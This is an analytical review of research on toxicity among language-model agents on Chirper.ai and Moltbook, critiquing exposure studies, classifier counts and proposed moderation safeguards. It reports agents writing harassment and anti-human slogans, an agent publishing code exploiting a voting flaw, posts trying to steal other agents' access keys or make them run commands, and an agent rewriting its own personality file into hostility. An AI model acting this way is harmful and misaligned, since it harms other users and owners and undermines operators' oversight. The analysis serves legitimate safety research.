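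These results don't show that language models are ruder than people. The fourfold difference is between Chirper's agents and Mastodon's bots, and many simple bots probably repost news or weather, which rarely contains insults. Moderators may also have deleted some of the worst human posts before the researchers collected them. And the agents wrote 18% of their text in Japanese and 8% in Chinese, languages in which Perspective may work less well.

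Some of the harassment on Chirper.ai was also aimed at accounts that didn't exist. About 31% of the agents' texts mentioned another account. Zhu and colleagues looked up 232,858 mentions of accounts that were missing from their data, and in 99.8% of those cases the account didn't exist. An insult to an invented user can still set the tone of a thread, but it doesn't hurt anyone in particular.

Li and colleagues sorted the toxic behaviour into rough types. Sexual harassment made up 38.5% of it, threats 21.4%, trolling 13.7% and identity hate 6.3%. Since under 3% of the texts were toxic, identity hate was probably below 0.2% of everything on the site. The identity hate was severe, with scores often above 0.8, and a few accounts wrote most of it.

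The hateful posts puzzled Li's team because ChatGPT refused their direct requests for racist posts, and the same model ran thousands of harmless agents on the site. The model probably produced hate on Chirper.ai because it always spoke as a character there. In Deshpande's experiments, a nasty character was enough to stop most refusals.

Humans were one of the main subjects of toxic posts in the later data. Hashemi and Macy found a hashtag calling for the killing of all humans, but only 91 agents took part in it, compared with 1,833 for the AI rights hashtag. Posts about humans were both angrier and more optimistic than the average post.

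Hashemi and Macy also found that most toxic posts came from many moderately toxic agents, as on human networks, rather than from a few extreme ones. In Li's data, a few accounts were responsible for much of the toxicity. Both findings could be right for their periods, since the models changed in between. The difference matters for moderation, because banning the worst accounts would have removed much of the toxicity in spring 2023 but perhaps not much of it a year later.

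### The exposure audit

Coppolillo and colleagues wanted to know whether encountering toxic posts makes an agent write toxic text. In the troll experiments by Tsirmpas and colleagues, agents mostly did not respond to toxic comments with toxic ones, but they saw only three comments at a time, while Chirper.ai's agents ran for months.

Nobody outside the company knows what each agent read. Coppolillo and colleagues first assumed that agents read the posts of accounts they follow, as people do, but those posts had no meaningful correlation with what the agents liked or commented on. A likely reason is that the software, by Fadaei's account, gives agents options that come mainly from recent activity on the site.

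The team therefore counted only the posts that an agent had commented on, calling the post a stimulus and the comment a response. Each can be toxic or not, which gives four combinations. For each combination, they computed the correlation across agents between the stimulus count and the response count, where 1 means the counts rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

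| | Number of non-toxic replies | Number of toxic replies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of non-toxic posts answered | 0.977 | 0.745 |
| Number of toxic posts answered | 0.957 | 0.749 |

Agents that had encountered more toxic posts wrote more toxic replies, with a correlation of 0.749. But they also wrote more polite replies, and that correlation was even stronger, at 0.957. Encountering non-toxic posts correlated with toxic replies almost as strongly as encountering toxic ones did, at 0.745. The obvious explanation is that some agents comment a lot and others hardly at all, so the busy ones encounter more posts and write more replies of both kinds.

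Coppolillo and colleagues plotted how the chance that an agent has written a toxic reply changes with the number of posts it has answered. The chance climbs steadily and reaches 100% at about 150 posts. When they plotted toxic and non-toxic posts separately, both curves rose, and the curve for toxic posts was significantly higher.

Finally, Coppolillo and colleagues tried to predict whether an agent had ever written a toxic reply, using only the number of toxic posts it had encountered. Four standard prediction methods were each right for about 87% of agents, with the best at 86.7%. Always guessing "yes" would be right for 61%, the share of agents with a toxic reply, so the number of toxic posts clearly helps with prediction. The researchers suggest that operators could monitor this number as an early warning, without needing access to the model or its instructions.

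### A network where exposure does nothing

All these results could appear on a network where toxic posts have no effect. Suppose that one post in ten is toxic, agents answer posts at random, and every reply has a 5% chance of being toxic regardless of the post it answers.

| Replies an agent has written | Toxic posts it has met, on average | Chance of at least one toxic reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 40% |
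| 50 | 5 | 92% |
| 150 | 15 | Over 99.9% |

The chance that an agent has written at least one toxic reply approaches certainty as it answers more posts, because each reply could be toxic. The number of toxic posts an agent has encountered would also be a good predictor of whether it had ever been toxic, because that number roughly tracks how many replies it has written.

The gap between the toxic and non-toxic curves would also appear. An agent that has met 15 toxic posts has written about 150 replies, so it has almost certainly written a toxic one. After meeting 15 non-toxic posts, an agent has written only about 17 replies, and the chance that at least one is toxic is about 58%. Toxic posts therefore look far more dangerous than the same number of non-toxic posts, although in this example they have no effect. Coppolillo and colleagues don't describe adjusting for an agent's total number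 of replies, so their curves may have this problem.

The audit omits a simple check, which is to repeat the prediction using the total number of replies instead of the toxic posts. If that worked just as well, the toxic posts would add nothing to the prediction. The audit also counts toxic posts over an agent's whole recorded history, including those it encountered after its first toxic reply. An early warning would have to rely on the posts from before that reply.

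Another result doesn't fit well with a strong effect of exposure. Coppolillo and colleagues split the toxic posts into a medium group, between the 90th and 95th percentiles, and a high group above that. If toxic posts provoke toxic replies, worse ones should presumably provoke more, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The team suggests that the effect levels off once a post is toxic enough. That may be so, but the same result would be expected if the count mainly reflects how busy an agent is. Failing to find a difference also doesn't prove that there is none.

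### Influence-driven and spontaneous toxicity

The audit also gives each agent two rates. The influence-driven toxic response rate is the share of toxic posts that the agent answered toxically:

influence-driven rate = toxic replies to toxic posts / toxic posts met

The spontaneous toxic response rate is the share of the agent's toxic replies that it wrote under non-toxic posts:

spontaneous rate = toxic replies to non-toxic posts / all toxic replies

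Suppose an agent has encountered 20 toxic posts, replied toxically to 5 of them, and written 5 more toxic replies elsewhere. Its influence-driven rate is 5/20, or 0.25, and its spontaneous rate is 5/10, or 0.5.

Across the agents, the two rates had a strong negative correlation (−0.814). Coppolillo and colleagues conclude that some toxic agents are reactive and mostly need provocation, while others are toxic on their own and less influenced by toxic posts. They propose treating the two kinds differently.

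However, the two rates are partly linked by arithmetic. Toxic replies to toxic posts count in the numerator of the influence-driven rate and the denominator of the spontaneous rate, so more of them raise the first and lower the second. A second agent might also meet 20 toxic posts and write 5 toxic replies elsewhere, but answer 15 of the toxic posts toxically. Its influence-driven rate would be 0.75 (15 of 20 toxic posts) and its spontaneous rate 0.25 (5 of 20 toxic replies). That spontaneous rate is lower than the first agent's, even though both agents wrote 5 unprovoked toxic replies.

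Agents with only one toxic reply make this worse. If that reply was to a toxic post, the agent's spontaneous rate is 0 and its influence-driven rate is above 0. If it was to a harmless post, the spontaneous rate is 1 and the influence-driven rate is 0. Many such agents would produce a strong negative correlation between the two rates regardless of how agents behave, and the audit doesn't report how many there were.

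Dividing by the number of non-toxic posts would test Coppolillo and colleagues' claim much better, and they have the counts to do it. If the agent in the first example had also answered 180 non-toxic posts, it would have been toxic under 5 of them, or 2.8%, compared with 25% of the toxic ones. This compares an agent with itself, so neither how much it posts nor how nasty its description is could explain the difference.

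The term "spontaneous" can also be misleading, because an agent may write an insult under a harmless post after reading ten hostile posts that it didn't answer. Coppolillo and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their measure probably underestimates how much hostile content agents see.

### Abusive comments under abusive posts

Zhu and colleagues come closer to a useful comparison by looking at the comments under each post instead of totals for each agent. On average, 16.7% of the comments under an abusive post were abusive, compared with 2.0% under other posts. They counted text as abusive if it scored above 0.5 in any of 12 categories from Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint. These categories include sexual and violent text, so "abusive" is broader than "toxic". Busy agents are unlikely to explain the eightfold difference, since they would comment under both kinds of post.

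Yet only 34,300 of the 207,045 abusive comments, or 16.6%, were under abusive posts. The share is small because abusive posts are rare. If 20 of 1,000 posts were abusive and each post had ten comments, the abusive posts would have about 33 abusive comments and the other 980 posts about 196, so around 15% of abusive comments would be under abusive posts.

The second figure may matter more to an operator. Removing every abusive post would directly prevent only about a sixth of the abusive comments, even if all the abusive comments under those posts were reactions to them. It could prevent more if agents carry hostility from one thread to another, but these data can't show whether they do.

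The eightfold difference doesn't have to mean that toxic posts provoke toxic replies, either. Agents choose which posts to answer, and one with a quarrelsome description may choose quarrelsome posts. Creators can also send agents into arguments. A post about a bitter political dispute may attract agents whose descriptions are about that dispute, and they might have been just as abusive under a polite post on the same subject.

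Agents in general don't seem drawn to abuse. Abusive posts got only 0.7% more comments than others, and insulting or harassing ones got fewer. Hashemi and Macy likewise found that 80% of the agents with toxic posts got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, though the other 20% got far more on their toxic ones. These averages could also hide a minority of agents that seek out fights.

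The detectors could also add to the difference. Zhu and colleagues found that abusive comments were closer in meaning to the post when the post was also abusive, and they suspect that agents were parroting the post. But some agents may have quoted an insult to object to it, and detectors often flag such comments too. Li and colleagues did see agents condemn toxic posts in their comments.

### Influence or similar agents finding each other

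Hashemi and Macy looked for influence in another way, by tracking how similar connected agents' posts were. Over a year, this similarity rose to about six times its starting level, including among agents that had no starting description. They consider this consistent with social influence, but call their work descriptive, not causal. The site changed its models during that year, and agents that move to the same model may start to sound alike even if they don't read one another. Comparing them with pairs of unconnected agents over the same months would help to rule this out.

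The researchers also checked whether toxic agents follow each other, using a measure that is 0 when connections ignore toxicity and 1 when toxic and non-toxic accounts are completely separate. It was 0.064 on Chirper.ai, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 for people in the two Twitter datasets of an earlier study. It rose to 0.100 when they compared agents with at least four toxic posts to agents with none. But another measure in their appendix suggests the opposite, because those two groups had 1.66 times as many connections with each other as chance would produce. At most, then, toxic agents cluster weakly. This makes an echo chamber of hostile accounts less likely, though who follows whom may not matter much on a site where agents don't mainly read the accounts they follow.

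Fadaei and colleagues show how one could separate the influence of the accounts an agent follows from the agent's choice of whom to follow on this network. They studied gendered language, not toxicity, and scored each agent's posts every week from "masculine" to "feminine". They used one model to test whether new follows were more likely between agents with similar scores, and a second to test whether an agent's score moved towards the previous week's average among the accounts it followed. The second model allowed for the agent's own usual level and for changes that affected the whole site that week. They found evidence of both effects.

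Nobody seems to have done the same for toxicity. Such an analysis would address several of the objections above, because an agent's usual level of toxicity already reflects its description, and site-wide changes would include some of the effect of new models. It would still need a better record of what agents read than the list of accounts they follow.

### Toxic agents with harmless descriptions

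Coppolillo and colleagues checked whether toxic agents had been instructed to be toxic, which would leave less for exposure to explain. They examined the descriptions of agents that had replied toxically to both toxic and non-toxic posts. They report that about 68% of the toxic agents had no such instruction, and take this as support for the role of exposure.

A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, made that judgement. The team asked it whether a description was meant to be toxic and gave hate speech, suicidal thoughts, conspiracy theories and sexual content as examples. That list is a poor match for what Detoxify measures. A fan of conspiracy theories may be polite. A bitter critic who despises everyone fits none of the examples and could easily be judged harmless. Most of the descriptions Gemini flagged were sexual.

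The audit also doesn't report what share of the agents that were never toxic had harmless descriptions, which is needed to interpret the 68%. If that share was also 68%, descriptions wouldn't help predict which agents become toxic, but if it was 95%, a toxic description would be a strong warning sign.

Data from Zhu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often agents write abuse when their descriptions are not abusive. The researchers ran the agents' descriptions through the same detectors as the posts and found 55,928 that were not abusive, about 85% of those they could read. Of the agents with these descriptions, 31% still wrote something abusive. Among those that did, an average of 4.9% of each agent's texts were abusive. (Hashemi and Macy's figure of 31% matches by coincidence, since it covers all agents and only toxic posts.)

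Agents with harmless descriptions were 85% of all agents and wrote 44% of the harassing texts (49,986), or about 0.9 each. The 15% with abusive descriptions wrote the other 56%, or about 6.4 each, roughly seven times as many. The difference may be even larger, because a detector that looks for abusive words would count a polite description of a very rude character as harmless.

Descriptions matter a great deal, but screening them would still miss nearly half of the harassment. The rest may come from exposure to toxic posts, the model's own low but steady rate of toxic output, or creators sending well-behaved agents into hostile threads. Coppolillo and colleagues couldn't compare models properly because two of them wrote most of the content.

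### An experiment with the exposure controlled

A controlled experiment avoids most of these problems because the researchers decide what each agent reads. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of simulated Reddit-style discussions. The first agent to reply had instructions to be hostile in one discussion and constructive in the other. Both discussions had the same opening post, the same order of agents, and the same neutral instructions for the later agents to act as engaged users. Any consistent difference in what the later agents wrote must therefore come from the first agent's behaviour.

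With GPT-4o-mini and 200 pairs, a hostile first agent raised the later agents' average Detoxify score by 0.27 when they could see the whole discussion and by 0.17 when they saw only the message they were answering. With a small Llama 3.1 model, the increase was 0.13 when agents saw that message and a running summary. Most later replies were probably still mild, with a smaller number of very hostile ones raising the average, since the top 5% scored above 0.89 in both GPT-4o-mini setups.

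This is good evidence that exposure can make an agent more toxic without instructions to be toxic. It conflicts somewhat with the result from Tsirmpas and colleagues, whose agents stayed polite around trolls, though the two studies used different models and instructions. Wang and colleagues also relied only on Detoxify, which may have flagged replies that repeated an insult in order to reject it.

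The effect was largest when the agents replied one after another in a single chain. In discussions with many branches, fewer of the later agents saw the hostile message, and the average rose less. Chirper.ai is presumably closer to the branching kind, since its agents choose from a changing list of recent posts, only a few of which are abusive. Exposure probably made some agents there more toxic. But five-sixths of the abusive comments were under posts that weren't abusive, so exposure is unlikely to have been the main cause unless agents carried over a lot of hostility from posts they had read elsewhere.

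## Moltbook: a forum for AI agents with newer models

Most agents on Chirper.ai ran on models from 2023. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that works much like Reddit, opened at the end of January 2026, when far newer models were available. But owners choose which model runs their agent, and nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the models behind the posts.

Within days the site was in the news because its agents seemed to be starting a religion and plotting against humanity. The Associated Press report *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) added that some people appeared to be posing as AI agents there. A hostile post on Moltbook could therefore come from a model acting alone, a model told what to write, or a person.

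### How agents join and post

Agents usually reach Moltbook through OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps an AI agent running on its owner's computer. The owner writes a persona file that describes the agent's personality. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents join and use the site. The agent's software sends Moltbook a registration request, which the owner confirms by email and with a post on X. OpenClaw's scheduler, called the heartbeat, then regularly has the agent download a checklist from Moltbook and follow it by reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Moltbook's staff can change what thousands of agents do by editing this checklist.

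There is no guarantee that a model wrote a given post on Moltbook. An owner can tell an agent what to say, or use its access key to send text straight to the site. In early February Moltbook added a test meant to keep people out, but a person can solve it by hand or with a language model, according to *When Agents Talk* by the security company 10a Labs (2026). Before that, outside investigators found the site's database unprotected, so that anyone could post as any agent, as Ning Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion*, a study from Tsinghua University.

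Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February (*Let There Be Claws*, 2026), and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) gives a total of over two million. The exposed database linked the 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues found far fewer agents that had ever posted, 120,811 by 9 March. Of the 53,809 agents with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% had been silent for more than two days when data collection ended. The team calls these agents dropouts, but two days is a short time and some may have come back.

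Meta confirmed on 10 March 2026 that it had bought the site, according to Republic World's *Meta Acquires AI Agent Social Network Moltbook* (2026). The Next Web reported in *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* that the founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, were to join Meta's AI research unit. Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Buys AI Social Network Moltbook as Superintelligence Labs Expands* that it was unclear whether Moltbook would stay open. Posting evidently continued. The October 2026 revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers more than 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents, compared with 1.3 million posts by the week of the sale. The main toxicity counts all end by 9 March, so they don't cover the site under Meta.

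### How much is toxic

In *Humans welcome to observe*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 44,376 posts from the site's first five days into five levels. "Edgy" means irony or mild provocation. "Toxic" covers insults, harassment and hate speech. One toxic example mocks an agent that had crowned itself king and demanded upvotes. "Manipulative" covers pressure such as appeals to fear, demands for obedience and anti-human rhetoric, and "malicious" covers scams and attempts to steal private data.

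10a Labs used nearly the same levels, without "edgy", for 228,684 posts up to 13 February. Zerhoudi and colleagues applied Jiang's scale to about 2.5 million posts and comments up to 9 March.

| Level | Jiang and colleagues | 10a Labs | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 73.0% | 81.7% | 39.2% |
| Edgy | 8.4% | Not used | 33.3% |
| Toxic | 10.4% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Manipulative | 6.7% | 12.9% | 17.3% |
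| Malicious | 1.4% | 1.5% | 7.2% |

Jiang's 10.4% is the highest toxic share, but 3,987 of the 4,634 toxic posts appeared in a single hour, between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 31 January. Jiang and colleagues found that busier hours generally had a larger share of harmful posts (correlation 0.769). They compare the agents to a crowd whose members lose their individual judgement.

Spam from one account is a simpler explanation for that hour. 10a Labs found that an account called Hackerclaw posted 4,999 times in one minute, at 16:06. The posts repeated a slogan that offered to trade upvotes and ended with "No more humans". Jiang's team counted almost the same number of harmful posts, 4,995, in the whole hour. They had labelled 381 posts by hand and used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to label the rest. It apparently labelled most copies of the slogan toxic and many of the other copies manipulative. Outside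 that hour, only about 1.8% of posts were toxic.

The flood also affects 10a Labs' figure. Hackerclaw and a second account, probably run by the same operator, together posted the slogan 5,295 times. If the classifier labelled every copy toxic, the rate for all other posts would be 1.4%. Zhu and colleagues found a similar rate on Chirper.ai, 1.3%, but they used different detectors, so the similarity doesn't show that newer models are just as toxic.

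10a Labs counted more than three times as many manipulative posts as toxic ones. The company acknowledges that its manipulative category probably includes too many posts, because agents often write in ways that look like pressure. The finding on malicious posts is more reliable because a security expert reviewed them. These posts include attempts to steal access keys and to get agents to install untrusted software, which can harm an agent's owner even when the post contains no insults.

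Zerhoudi's figures are the least certain. The team converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then gave it the label of the most similar group of posts in Jiang's data. They say two human experts labelled those posts, but GPT-5.2 labelled all but 381. Each label also had 20 reference groups, however rare it was, which may have led the method to assign rare labels too often. For example, it labelled 48.5% of texts about economics as malicious, compared with 6.3% in Jiang's data. The later period and the added comments could explain some of the difference, but probably not all.

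### Where toxic texts cluster and who writes them

Politics has the highest share of toxic texts in both studies, at 36.9% in Jiang's and 35.6% in Zerhoudi's, but political texts are so rare that they make up only a few per cent of all toxic texts. In Jiang's data, 30.3% of posts with general opinions were toxic, compared with 5.4% in Zerhoudi's. The flood is a likely reason for the difference, because opinion posts jumped from 556 to 3,018 in the hour it took place. Of the technical posts, 93.1% were safe.

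Zerhoudi and colleagues found that just ten of 30,528 accounts wrote 20.5% of all text labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious. One operator may well have run five of the ten, since about 64–65% of each account's texts were harmful and each had between 11,000 and 13,400 upvotes. The most prolific account mostly repeated itself, with an average similarity of 0.93 between its comments, where 1 means identical.

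The team also checked how often comments had the same label as the post above them. The labels matched for 29.8% of toxic comments and 61.0% of safe comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that toxicity comes mainly from the commenters and depends little on the post.

But a low match is expected when only 3.1% of all texts are toxic. If posts were toxic at the same rate and comments landed on them at random, about 3% of toxic comments would be under toxic posts. The actual figure is about 30%, almost ten times as high. Safe comments were under safe posts only about 1.6 times as often as chance would produce. Toxic comments therefore gather under toxic posts, but as on Chirper.ai, this doesn't show that the posts provoked them.

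### Upvotes for nearly everything

Reddit relies partly on its users to moderate by downvoting bad posts, which makes those posts less visible. The votes an account receives add up to its karma, a public reputation score. Moltbook copied this system, but its agents almost never downvote. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 3,156,630 upvotes and 19,340 downvotes on posts, or about 163 to 1. The 6.7 million comments received only 1,084 downvotes. The team reports that downvotes are typically 10–20% of all votes on Reddit.

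The ten accounts with the most harmful texts received 368 upvotes for every downvote, so other agents disapproved of them even less than of the average post. One of the ten, 99.1% of whose texts were harmful, received 165 of the group's 218 downvotes, but even it had 36 upvotes for each downvote. Agents did sometimes object. Jiang and colleagues found that one of the ten most downvoted posts in the first days asked agents to run a command on their owners' computers.

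Karma was also a poor guide to how active an agent was. Its correlation with activity across all agents was almost zero (0.05), and the account with the most karma, about 235,000, had written four posts.

Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the lack of voting to Moltbook's instructions. A reference file encouraged agents to upvote helpful posts, but the checklist they worked through had no such step until about 1 March. The researchers conclude that agents follow the checklist and ignore general advice. They have good evidence that limits on activity work, since new agents' first-day actions fell by 88% overnight when Moltbook capped what they could do. The evidence on voting is much weaker. After Moltbook added a checklist step to upvote anything the agents enjoyed, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with one fell slightly. These figures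 cover only four days. The new step also didn't cover downvotes, so it could hardly have made harmful posts less visible.

Early vote totals are also unreliable because the voting system had a flaw. In *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), the top post has 730,718 upvotes, though the data contain only 27,269 agents. One agent had published working code that exploited the flaw. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that a tenth of the posts had 96.6% of all upvotes, and the flaw could have contributed to this. In Zerhoudi's later data, no post has more than 7,858 upvotes, so Moltbook presumably removed the false votes.

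Four posts weaken the claim in *Agents in the Wild* that the site rewarded attacks. Posts that tried to manipulate or exploit other agents scored an average of 309, compared with 51 for normal posts. But the four top-scoring posts, all of which the team classed as manipulation, have nearly 2.8 million points between them, which adds 174 points to the average across all 15,915 attacks in the data. Three of the four came from accounts that Li attributes to a single operator, so the scores may show little about what other agents liked.

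### Friendly words and a neutral tone

In the same study, the agents appeared friendly towards people. Zhang's team searched 137,485 posts for keywords and counted 13,644 as pro-human and 646 as anti-human, a ratio of 21 to 1.

Hackerclaw's flood falls within the period they studied and had almost eight times as many posts as they counted as anti-human in total. Either the keywords didn't match "No more humans" or the archive they used missed most of the flood. Adding the 5,295 posts with the slogan would cut the ratio to about 2 to 1. Since one operator can change the result that much, neither ratio is a good guide to what most agents write.

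Moltbook's instructions may have raised the pro-human count by suggesting that agents share something they had helped their human with. Li found the phrase "my human" and its variants in 17.2% of early posts. If Zhang's keywords include similar phrases, agents may have written many of the pro-human posts just because the site suggested it.

In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) used two classifiers to measure the tone of about 232,000 posts from Moltbook's first 12 days. One rated 66.6% of posts neutral, 19.5% positive and 13.9% negative. The other labeled each post's main emotion, which was anger in just 63 posts (0.03%). Brach and colleagues suggest that safety training is the reason, and that agents left to talk among themselves default to curiosity and approval.

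That is plausible, and it fits the earlier tests in which instruction-trained models wrote little toxic text after harmless prompts. But the team didn't compare agents with and without safety training, and Moltbook instructed agents to be the friend who shows up, which could produce a pleasant tone by itself.

10a Labs labelled 8,453 posts toxic in a similar period, more than 100 times the number Brach's team found angry. Both counts could be right because they measure different things. An insult told as a joke or a cheerful slogan about getting rid of humans is toxic but may not sound angry. A keyword search counts a phrase even in a post that argues against it. A language model can consider the rest of the post, but its answer depends on the definitions in its instructions, and 10a Labs put much anti-human rhetoric under "manipulative". To compare the methods properly, someone would have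 to run them all on the same posts and have people read those where the results differ.

### Telling human prompting from autonomous posting

Li tried to use the timing of posts to identify which agents were acting on their own. An agent that posts only when its heartbeat wakes it should post at fairly even intervals, whether the heartbeat comes every four hours or more, as Li assumed, or every 30 minutes, as Zerhoudi's team describe. A person can prompt an agent at any time, which makes the intervals less even.

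The measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their average:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of gaps / average gap

An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. If the gaps are 1, 1, 1 and 21 hours, the average is 6 hours and the standard deviation is about 8.7, and dividing the second by the first gives a score of 1.4. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and scores above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Only 7,807 of 22,020 agents had the three posts needed for a score. Of those, 26.5% looked autonomous, 36.8% looked human-prompted and the rest were in between.

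Li then looked for the first agent to post about each of six topics that had gone viral.

| Topic | Posting pattern of the first agent |
|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular |
| The religion, called Crustafarianism | Very irregular |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Very irregular |
| Hostility to humans | In between (0.88) |
| "My human" | Too few posts to tell |
| A secret language | Too few posts to tell |

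None of the six came from a clearly autonomous agent, and Li concludes that the viral stories were overwhelmingly human-driven. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because only four of the first agents had a score and only about a quarter of all scored agents looked autonomous. Four scored agents picked at random would include none that looked autonomous about 29% of the time (0.735⁴).

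The score for hostility to humans is also compatible with an agent acting alone. The heartbeat makes an agent check the site, but it doesn't have to post each time. If an agent posted at a random quarter of its heartbeats, its coefficient of variation would be about 0.87, almost the same as the 0.88 of the first agent to post anti-human text.

Li's second test uses an outage in early February, when Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours. Afterwards, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular patterns, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that irregular agents have people actively running them.

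However, the outage itself could make an agent look irregular. Suppose an agent posts every four hours, misses 44 hours and then resumes that schedule. With ten normal gaps and the one long one, its score is about 1.5, well inside the range for human prompting. Li's description of the method doesn't mention excluding the outage. Agents that posted both before and after it would be the most affected, and many of the early returners were probably among them.

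Irregular timing can also come from a program. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular patterns in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still posting at the end of their study, often with less than a minute between actions. That is too fast for a person typing, so these agents were probably running scripts. A person still set up each script, but that is different from telling an agent what to say. Li acknowledges that there is no set of posts with a known origin to check the method against.

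Other evidence also suggests human steering. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, who found that several widely shared screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on Moltbook. Li also found that four accounts wrote 32.4% of all comments in the study, nearly all on one day. When two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which points to one operator. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during business hours in Europe and North America, though some of that could be owners switching off their computers at night.

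The viral posts are therefore poor evidence that agents turn against people when left alone. Anti-human text was already rare before the outage, at 0.43% of posts by Li's keyword count, and it fell to 0.14% after the restart. That drop would make sense if a few people had been producing much of it. The largest burst of hostility to humans was one operator's slogan. But Li's method can't show that no agent wrote such a post unprompted. The toxicity rates for the whole site also can't be treated as rates for language models, because people wrote an unknown share of the text.

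Who wrote a hostile post makes little difference to the agents that read it. Li estimates that human influence halves about every 0.65 steps down a chain of replies, but the estimate is based on features such as length, so it doesn't show whether the hostility of a planted post fades too. The decline mostly reflects replies being shorter than posts. Threads started by human-prompted agents went from 108 words in the opening post to 19 two replies down, and threads started by autonomous agents shrank in the same way, from 113 words to 22.

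## Safeguards for platforms whose accounts are language models

An operator can take measures against toxic posts at several points, from when someone creates an agent to the hours after it has posted. Researchers have tested some of these measures, mostly in simulations, and have only proposed others.

### Choosing the model and checking descriptions

The choice of model can greatly affect how much hate agents write. In the HateBench replication, Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote hate in 68% of its outputs and GPT-OSS-20b in none. The operator of a site like Chirper.ai chooses the model for every agent, but on Moltbook each owner chooses. *When Agents Talk* describes the risk that an owner will put harmful instructions in an agent's files and a model with weak safeguards will carry them out at scale.

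An agent's personality description can also affect its writing more than the choice of model does. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 agents on Moltbook for a week, changing one part of the set-up at a time. The average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 to 261 words across different personality files on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 92 to 216 words across different models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4. The agent with an argumentative personality used about 33 phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences, compared with 11 for the default agent and at most 20 for agents on any of the other models.

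Wilson and colleagues conclude that personality matters most, but their comparison favours that result. They chose personalities that were as different as possible and reminded those agents in every session to follow their personality files, while the agents in the model comparison got no such reminder. Each setting also had only one agent, and the team measured style, not toxicity.

A detector or a language model can easily screen each agent's description when the agent is created. On Chirper.ai, though, this would have missed nearly half of the harassment, partly because the software there has each agent expand its description into a longer backstory. Zhu and colleagues found that 1,497 agents, 2.7% of those with harmless descriptions, wrote something abusive into their backstories. An operator should therefore screen the backstory too.

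Agents may also drift from their descriptions. Hashemi and Macy found that agents' posts resembled their descriptions less over time. Still, a classifier given only the description predicted whether an agent was for or against humans with an F1 of 0.80, and adding the posts and opinions of the accounts around the agent raised this only to 0.83.

Some agents can rewrite their own personality files. Wilson's team cite a case in which this led to hostile behaviour, and they did not let their own agents do it. An operator that stores the files can check them again after every change. Moltbook can't easily do this, because the files are on the owners' computers.

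### Chain of Social Thought

The next chance to intervene is just before an agent posts. Hashemi and Macy propose a step called Chain of Social Thought, which prompts the agent to consider how its post could affect other people's emotions. They report that it could reduce harmful activity by 42% (43% elsewhere in the paper).

Researchers selected 500 Chirper.ai agents that had written toxic posts and split them evenly into two groups with similar average toxicity. They showed each agent in the control group a toxic post it had written earlier and asked whether it was willing to share the post again. The other group got the same question with one extra sentence about considering others' emotions. These agents were 43% less willing to share the post.

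The test measured what agents said they would do, as Hashemi and Macy acknowledge, and no agent posted anything. The extra sentence also strongly hints at which answer the researchers want. Hashemi and Macy don't report how many agents in each group agreed to repeat a toxic post. If 60% of the control group did, a 43% reduction would leave about 34% still willing to repeat one after thinking about its effects.

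They also did not ask about harmless posts. A reminder that made agents less willing to post anything would also greatly reduce harmful posts, but the platform would lose good posts too. And a model playing a bully might consider other people's feelings and post anyway, because the character wants to hurt them.

In a better test, the operator would add the sentence to the instructions of a random half of a platform's agents for a month, then count the toxic and harmless posts from each half. This would cost almost nothing.

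### Limiting what agents read and remember

Coppolillo and colleagues propose three measures to use while agents are interacting: dashboards that track each agent's reach and interactions, quarantine for agents with unusually high exposure to toxic posts, and logs of what each agent has encountered. They base these proposals on their finding that the number of toxic posts an agent had answered predicted whether it had ever been toxic, but they did not test any of the measures.

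That number is a poor basis for quarantine, partly because busy agents have high counts. The prediction methods would also have flagged about 59% of all agents, judging from the precision and recall the team report. An operator would need a stricter cut-off to quarantine only the most extreme cases, and the audit gives no accuracy for one. The share of toxic posts among those an agent reads would probably be a fairer measure. Operators can calculate it because, unlike outside researchers, they can record everything their software puts into a model's input.

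It is also unclear what quarantine would achieve. Coppolillo and colleagues don't know whether an agent recovers after a period of harmless reading. If the agent keeps a memory of past conversations, it may return from quarantine with the same hostile material in its input.

Wang and colleagues tested ways of cleaning that material in their simulated Reddit discussions. Many agents keep a running summary because a long conversation won't fit in the input. With GPT-4o-mini, the summaries of hostile discussions averaged only 0.085 on Detoxify, and none reached 0.5, so a detector would have passed all of them. Yet a summary can leave out every insult and still convey to the next agent that the discussion is hostile, which Wang's team call memory laundering. The size of the effect is uncertain. When agents saw only the summary, their toxicity rose by 0.097 on one of the team's measures and by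 just 0.012 on another.

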